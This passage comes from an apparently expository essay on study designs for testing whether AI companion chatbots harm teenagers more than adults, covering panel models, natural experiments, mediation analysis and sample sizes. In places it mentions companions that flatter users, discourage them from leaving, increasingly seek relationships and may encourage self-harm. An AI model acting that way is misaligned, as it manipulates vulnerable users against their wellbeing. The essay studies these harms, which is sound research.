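score = average for that round + person's usual distance from the average + departure from usual

Suppose the average loneliness score in a group is 20. Mia usually scores 5 points above the average, and this month she scores 27. The ordinary model treats her as 7 points lonelier than average. The random-intercept model treats 5 of those points as a stable trait and the other 2 as a departure from her usual level. It does the same for her use of the companion, and then relates the departures to each other:

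loneliness departure now = β × previous loneliness departure + γ × previous use departure + error

If γ is positive, people tend to be lonelier than usual after using a companion more than usual. To test for an age difference, researchers would estimate γ separately in teenagers and adults and compare the two values.

Usami writes that the ordinary and random-intercept versions of the model often give different results for the size of an effect, its direction and even whether it is positive or negative. Stable differences between adolescents can account for most of the variation in their scores. In *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour*, they accounted for 64.5 to 70.9 per cent, leaving about a third for studying change.

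The random-intercept model has limits of its own:

- It needs at least three rounds of data, so neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues could have used it reliably. Hu had three rounds, but the model did not produce stable estimates, and the published results come from an ordinary one.
- It removes only influences that stay constant. If Mia's boyfriend leaves her in March, she may both talk to the companion more and become lonelier, and γ may be positive even if the companion does nothing. Rohrer and Murayama therefore warn that data on change within a person are helpful but not sufficient to prove causation.
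- It assumes that a person's usual level is unrelated to their departures from it. That would be wrong if the use of companions kept climbing among lonely teenagers but stayed flat among others.
- It can absorb the very harm that researchers are looking for. If a companion made Mia permanently lonelier before the study began, the model would count that loneliness as part of her trait.

Questionnaires six months apart will also miss short-lived effects, such as a bad conversation that upsets someone for three days. In *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being*, which covered people aged 10 to 18, talking more than usual with parents predicted only slightly better well-being at the next round (0.027), and seeing friends more than usual predicted no improvement (−0.004). Few people would conclude from this that friends do not matter to teenagers, so an equally small result for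 companions would be hard to interpret. It would also be hard to obtain, because detecting a coefficient of 0.027 from one round to the next takes roughly 10,800 people, and detecting a difference of that size between two age groups takes roughly 43,000. More frequent measurements would reduce both numbers.

Long studies also lose participants. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their survey of adult Character.AI users after a year, 63 per cent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The heaviest users were less likely than others to return. If the heaviest teenage users drop out because they are doing badly, while the heaviest adult users drop out because they are busy, the study could miss a real age difference or show one that does not exist.

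Observational studies raise fewer ethical problems than trials, but they still raise some. An ethics board allowed Maheux and colleagues to analyse the Aura records without asking the children's permission because the data did not identify them. Researchers who linked a teenager's conversations to her depression scores would have to ask her permission, and probably her parents', and decide what to do if she wrote that she wanted to die.

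### Natural experiments

Laws and company rules sometimes change who can use a companion for reasons unrelated to how any particular user is doing. When New York's restrictions take effect in January 2027, researchers could measure how teenagers' loneliness changes there and subtract the change among teenagers in states without such a law. If the average score rose by 1 point in New York and 2 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law would be −1 point. This assumes that New York's average would have risen by 2 points without the law. The assumption is more believable if the states followed similar trends for several years beforehand.

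Researchers could also compare people just below a companion app's age limit with people just above it. Character.AI, for example, gives people access to its chatbots when they turn 18. Groups born a few weeks apart are, on average, very similar in maturity, family background and experience with technology. If loneliness jumps at the 18th birthday, access to companions is a plausible cause.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Eighteen-year-olds also gain other legal rights and access to some other apps and websites. Someone who turned 18 a month ago has had access for only a month, so slow harms will not have appeared yet. Comparing people further from their birthday allows more time for harm but makes the groups less alike. The Aura records could not support this design because they give only a child's year of birth.

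Age limits also fail to keep out all younger users. In those records, a fifth of 10- to 12-year-olds used AI apps, although American privacy rules are meant to keep most children under 13 off such services. Suppose 10 per cent of people use companions just before they turn 18 and 18 per cent just after. If using one makes a person 0.2 standard deviations lonelier, average loneliness will rise by only 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.016 standard deviations. Detecting that would take at least 122,500 people close to their 18th birthday. Few surveys include that many, but a school system or health service might have the records.

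Most importantly, a comparison at 18 estimates the effect of access at 18, not at 13. A 13-year-old differs from a 17-year-old in every way that matters to the argument about development. Researchers might learn something about younger users from a limit at 13 or 16, if companies enforced it. But rules that apply only to minors don't take access away from 30-year-olds, so researchers can't use them alone to compare how teenagers and adults respond to losing it.

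Changes that affect users of every age at once are better suited to the question. If a service goes down for a week or makes its chatbots less affectionate overnight, researchers can compare how 16-year-olds and 30-year-olds fare before and after. Existing studies of this kind, such as one on Replika's removal of erotic role-play, have relied on social media posts, which seldom reveal a user's age.

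Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They matched people who had begun using companions with similar people who had not, and compared how their writing changed. The users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an article from the Finnish computing institute HIIT. The article describes the work as one of the first causal studies of its kind, but "causal" is too strong because matching can account only for differences that appear in the data. Many of the 18 users the team interviewed had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown, and people in that position might have written sadder posts anyway.

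Natural experiments have a great ethical advantage because they expose nobody to a new risk. Their main drawback is the intrusion on privacy, since researchers need exact birth dates and often health or school records.

### Whether reward sensitivity carries the effect

If one of these studies finds that companions harm teenagers more than adults, researchers would want to know whether reward sensitivity is the reason. The usual tool is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the simplest version, researchers multiply the companion's effect on that step by the association between the step and the outcome.

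A hypothetical trial might find that a warm chatbot increases teenagers' enjoyment of its attention by 0.5 standard deviations, and that among teenagers with the same chatbot, each additional standard deviation of enjoyment goes with 0.2 standard deviations more loneliness. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.10. This would not establish that enjoying the attention causes the harm, because the trial randomized the chatbot, not the enjoyment. If teenagers who were already becoming lonely also enjoyed the attention more, the same 0.10 would appear even if enjoyment did no harm.

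In their trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to use Replika or play word games, but they did not randomize how human Replika seemed to people. Their conclusion that this perception explains Replika's social effects therefore depends on a correlation. The problem is worse in surveys such as Xiao's, which measured companion use, displacement and loneliness only once and so could not establish which came first.

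Reward sensitivity is also an odd candidate for a mediator, because in Prinstein's account teenagers already have it when they start talking to a chatbot, and the chatbot does not cause it. Researchers should instead measure it before teenagers use a chatbot, then test whether it predicts who comes to harm and accounts for the age gap. The results would still only be suggestive, since the most reward-sensitive teenagers may also sleep less or have riskier friends. An unreliable measure would also leave part of the age gap unexplained, even if reward sensitivity were the whole reason for it.

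Researchers also need to decide which system each measure represents. Meisel and colleagues point out that some have used the same measures, such as acting without thinking, to represent cognitive control in one study and the reward system in another. If a measure can be interpreted either way, almost any result could seem to support the imbalance theory.

An experiment that changed the reward itself would be more convincing. Researchers could give teenagers and adults equally helpful chatbots, some that praised them often and some that rarely did. If praise makes companions more dangerous to teenagers, reducing it should reduce harm more in teenagers than in adults, and most of all in the teenagers most sensitive to reward. Another experiment could test the role of inexperience by teaching some participants how companions flatter people and discourage them from leaving. If the lesson closed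 the gap in harm between teenagers and adults, inexperience would be the better explanation.

A study could also compare classmates of the same age who are at different stages of puberty. They have had similar amounts of schooling and freedom but can be years apart in physical development. Steinberg's account links the surge in reward-seeking to puberty, so the harm should be greater in those who are further along.

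### Outcomes, rare harms and changing products

Researchers should measure loneliness and depression, but also time with friends, sleep, schoolwork and whether people can stop using the companion when they want to. Namvarpour and colleagues found descriptions of disrupted school and social lives in the Reddit posts. But measuring more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a study tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one will be statistically significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

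Researchers should name one or two main outcomes in advance, because the choice of measure can change the result. In Folk and Dunn's year-long study, the apparent effect of chatbots depended on the measure of loneliness. Researchers should also check that their questions mean the same thing at different ages. A 14-year-old who says she has nobody to talk to may be thinking of lunchtime at school, while a 30-year-old who says the same may be thinking of the years since a divorce.

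A one-month trial is too short. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their health four weeks later, and the friendships that a companion might displace can take longer than that to fade. A good trial would measure people before it began, after a month and after a year, then follow them for some months after they lost access to the companion to see how quickly they recovered.

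Even the largest trial here would be far too small to study suicide. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 12,544 people, half of them using the companion, would have a 53 per cent chance of including no such case. To detect a doubling of the risk from one to two in 10,000, researchers would need about 470,000 people, and more to compare age groups. A trial that finds no average harm therefore cannot rule out rare but serious harm, or rare benefits such as the relief from suicidal thoughts that some Replika users described in the survey De Freitas cites.

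To study rare harms, researchers could identify people who needed hospital treatment after harming themselves and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who did not. This takes hundreds of cases instead of hundreds of thousands of volunteers. However, distress can lead to both heavy chatbot use and self-harm, so a link between the two would not by itself show that chatbots caused the harm. Transcripts would help establish whether a chatbot encouraged or discouraged self-harm. Testers can also send a chatbot the same messages while posing as users of different ages, which would show whether its replies differ, but not how they affect people.

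A product may change during a year-long trial. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its chatbots during their study. Results for a named app therefore go out of date quickly. Results for a particular feature, such as frequent praise or memory of earlier conversations, should last longer, because researchers can measure the same feature in next year's products. They would still need to repeat the trial occasionally, in case the feature has a stronger effect in a more capable chatbot.

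Companies could answer some of these questions much faster than universities. They commonly test changes by giving different versions to randomly chosen users, and a popular service could include 12,544 people in a test within hours. They also know which version each person used and for how long. They usually lack information about users' lives away from the screen, but independent researchers could collect it by surveying a random sample of users of each version, including adults.

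Access on those terms would need conditions. Researchers should register each test before anyone knows the outcome, because a company that could choose which results to release would have a reason to hold back the bad ones. A company also should not enrol children without their knowledge in a test of how to keep them talking. Without a company's help, university teams could pool their efforts. Hopelab found that 52 of the researchers and professionals it surveyed were already studying young people and AI, but they had no shared network. If sixteen teams each ran the same trial with 784 people, together they would have the 12,544 needed to detect an age difference of 0.1.

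### What each result would mean

A result can count against a special risk only if it is precise enough. Suppose researchers decide beforehand that an age difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations is too small to matter. A trial with 3,136 people has a margin of error of 0.14 either way, so even if it finds no difference, a difference of 0.1 remains possible. With 12,544 people the margin is 0.07, and the same finding would rule out a difference of 0.1. The effects in the table are invented. Positive numbers mean harm in standard deviations, and the trials have 12,544 people unless the row gives another number.

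| Possible result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| Harm of 0.20 in teenagers, with no adults in the study | Companions harm teenagers. The result does not address a special risk. |
| Teenagers 0.20, adults 0.05 (difference 0.15 ± 0.07) | The same use harms teenagers more. The cause could be reward sensitivity, inexperience or something else. |
| Teenagers 0.20, adults 0.20 (difference 0.00 ± 0.07) | Companions harm both groups. This refutes a special risk of 0.1 or more for that product and outcome. |
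| Teenagers 0.05, adults 0.20 (difference −0.15 ± 0.07) | Adults suffer more from the same use. This refutes the special-risk claim for that product and outcome. |
| Teenagers 0.15, adults 0.05, in a trial with 3,136 people (difference 0.10 ± 0.14) | The question remains open, even if the effect is statistically significant only in teenagers. |
| Teenagers 0.00, adults 0.00 (difference 0.00 ± 0.07) | There is no sizeable average harm at either age. Rare severe harms remain possible. |
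| Adolescents work harder than adults for praise from a chatbot, but a large trial finds equal harm | Chatbot attention is more rewarding in adolescence, but this does not translate into greater harm. |
| Adolescents work harder than adults for praise from a peer, but not from a chatbot | Adolescents are especially sensitive to peers. The argument does not extend to chatbots. |
| Harm is greatest at 11 and falls steadily to 25 | Younger users are at greater risk, but the pattern fits inexperience or weak control better than a peak in reward sensitivity. |
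| Harm peaks at about 16, is greatest in the most reward-sensitive, and falls most in teenagers when the chatbot stops praising them | Reward sensitivity explains at least part of a special developmental risk. |
| Teenagers suffer more harm, but reducing praise does not narrow the gap, while teaching them about flattery does | Teenagers are at greater risk because of inexperience, which refutes the reward explanation but not the special risk. |
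| Loneliness jumps at the 18th birthday, when access begins | Access may be harmful at 18. The result does not reveal the effect at 13 or at 30. |
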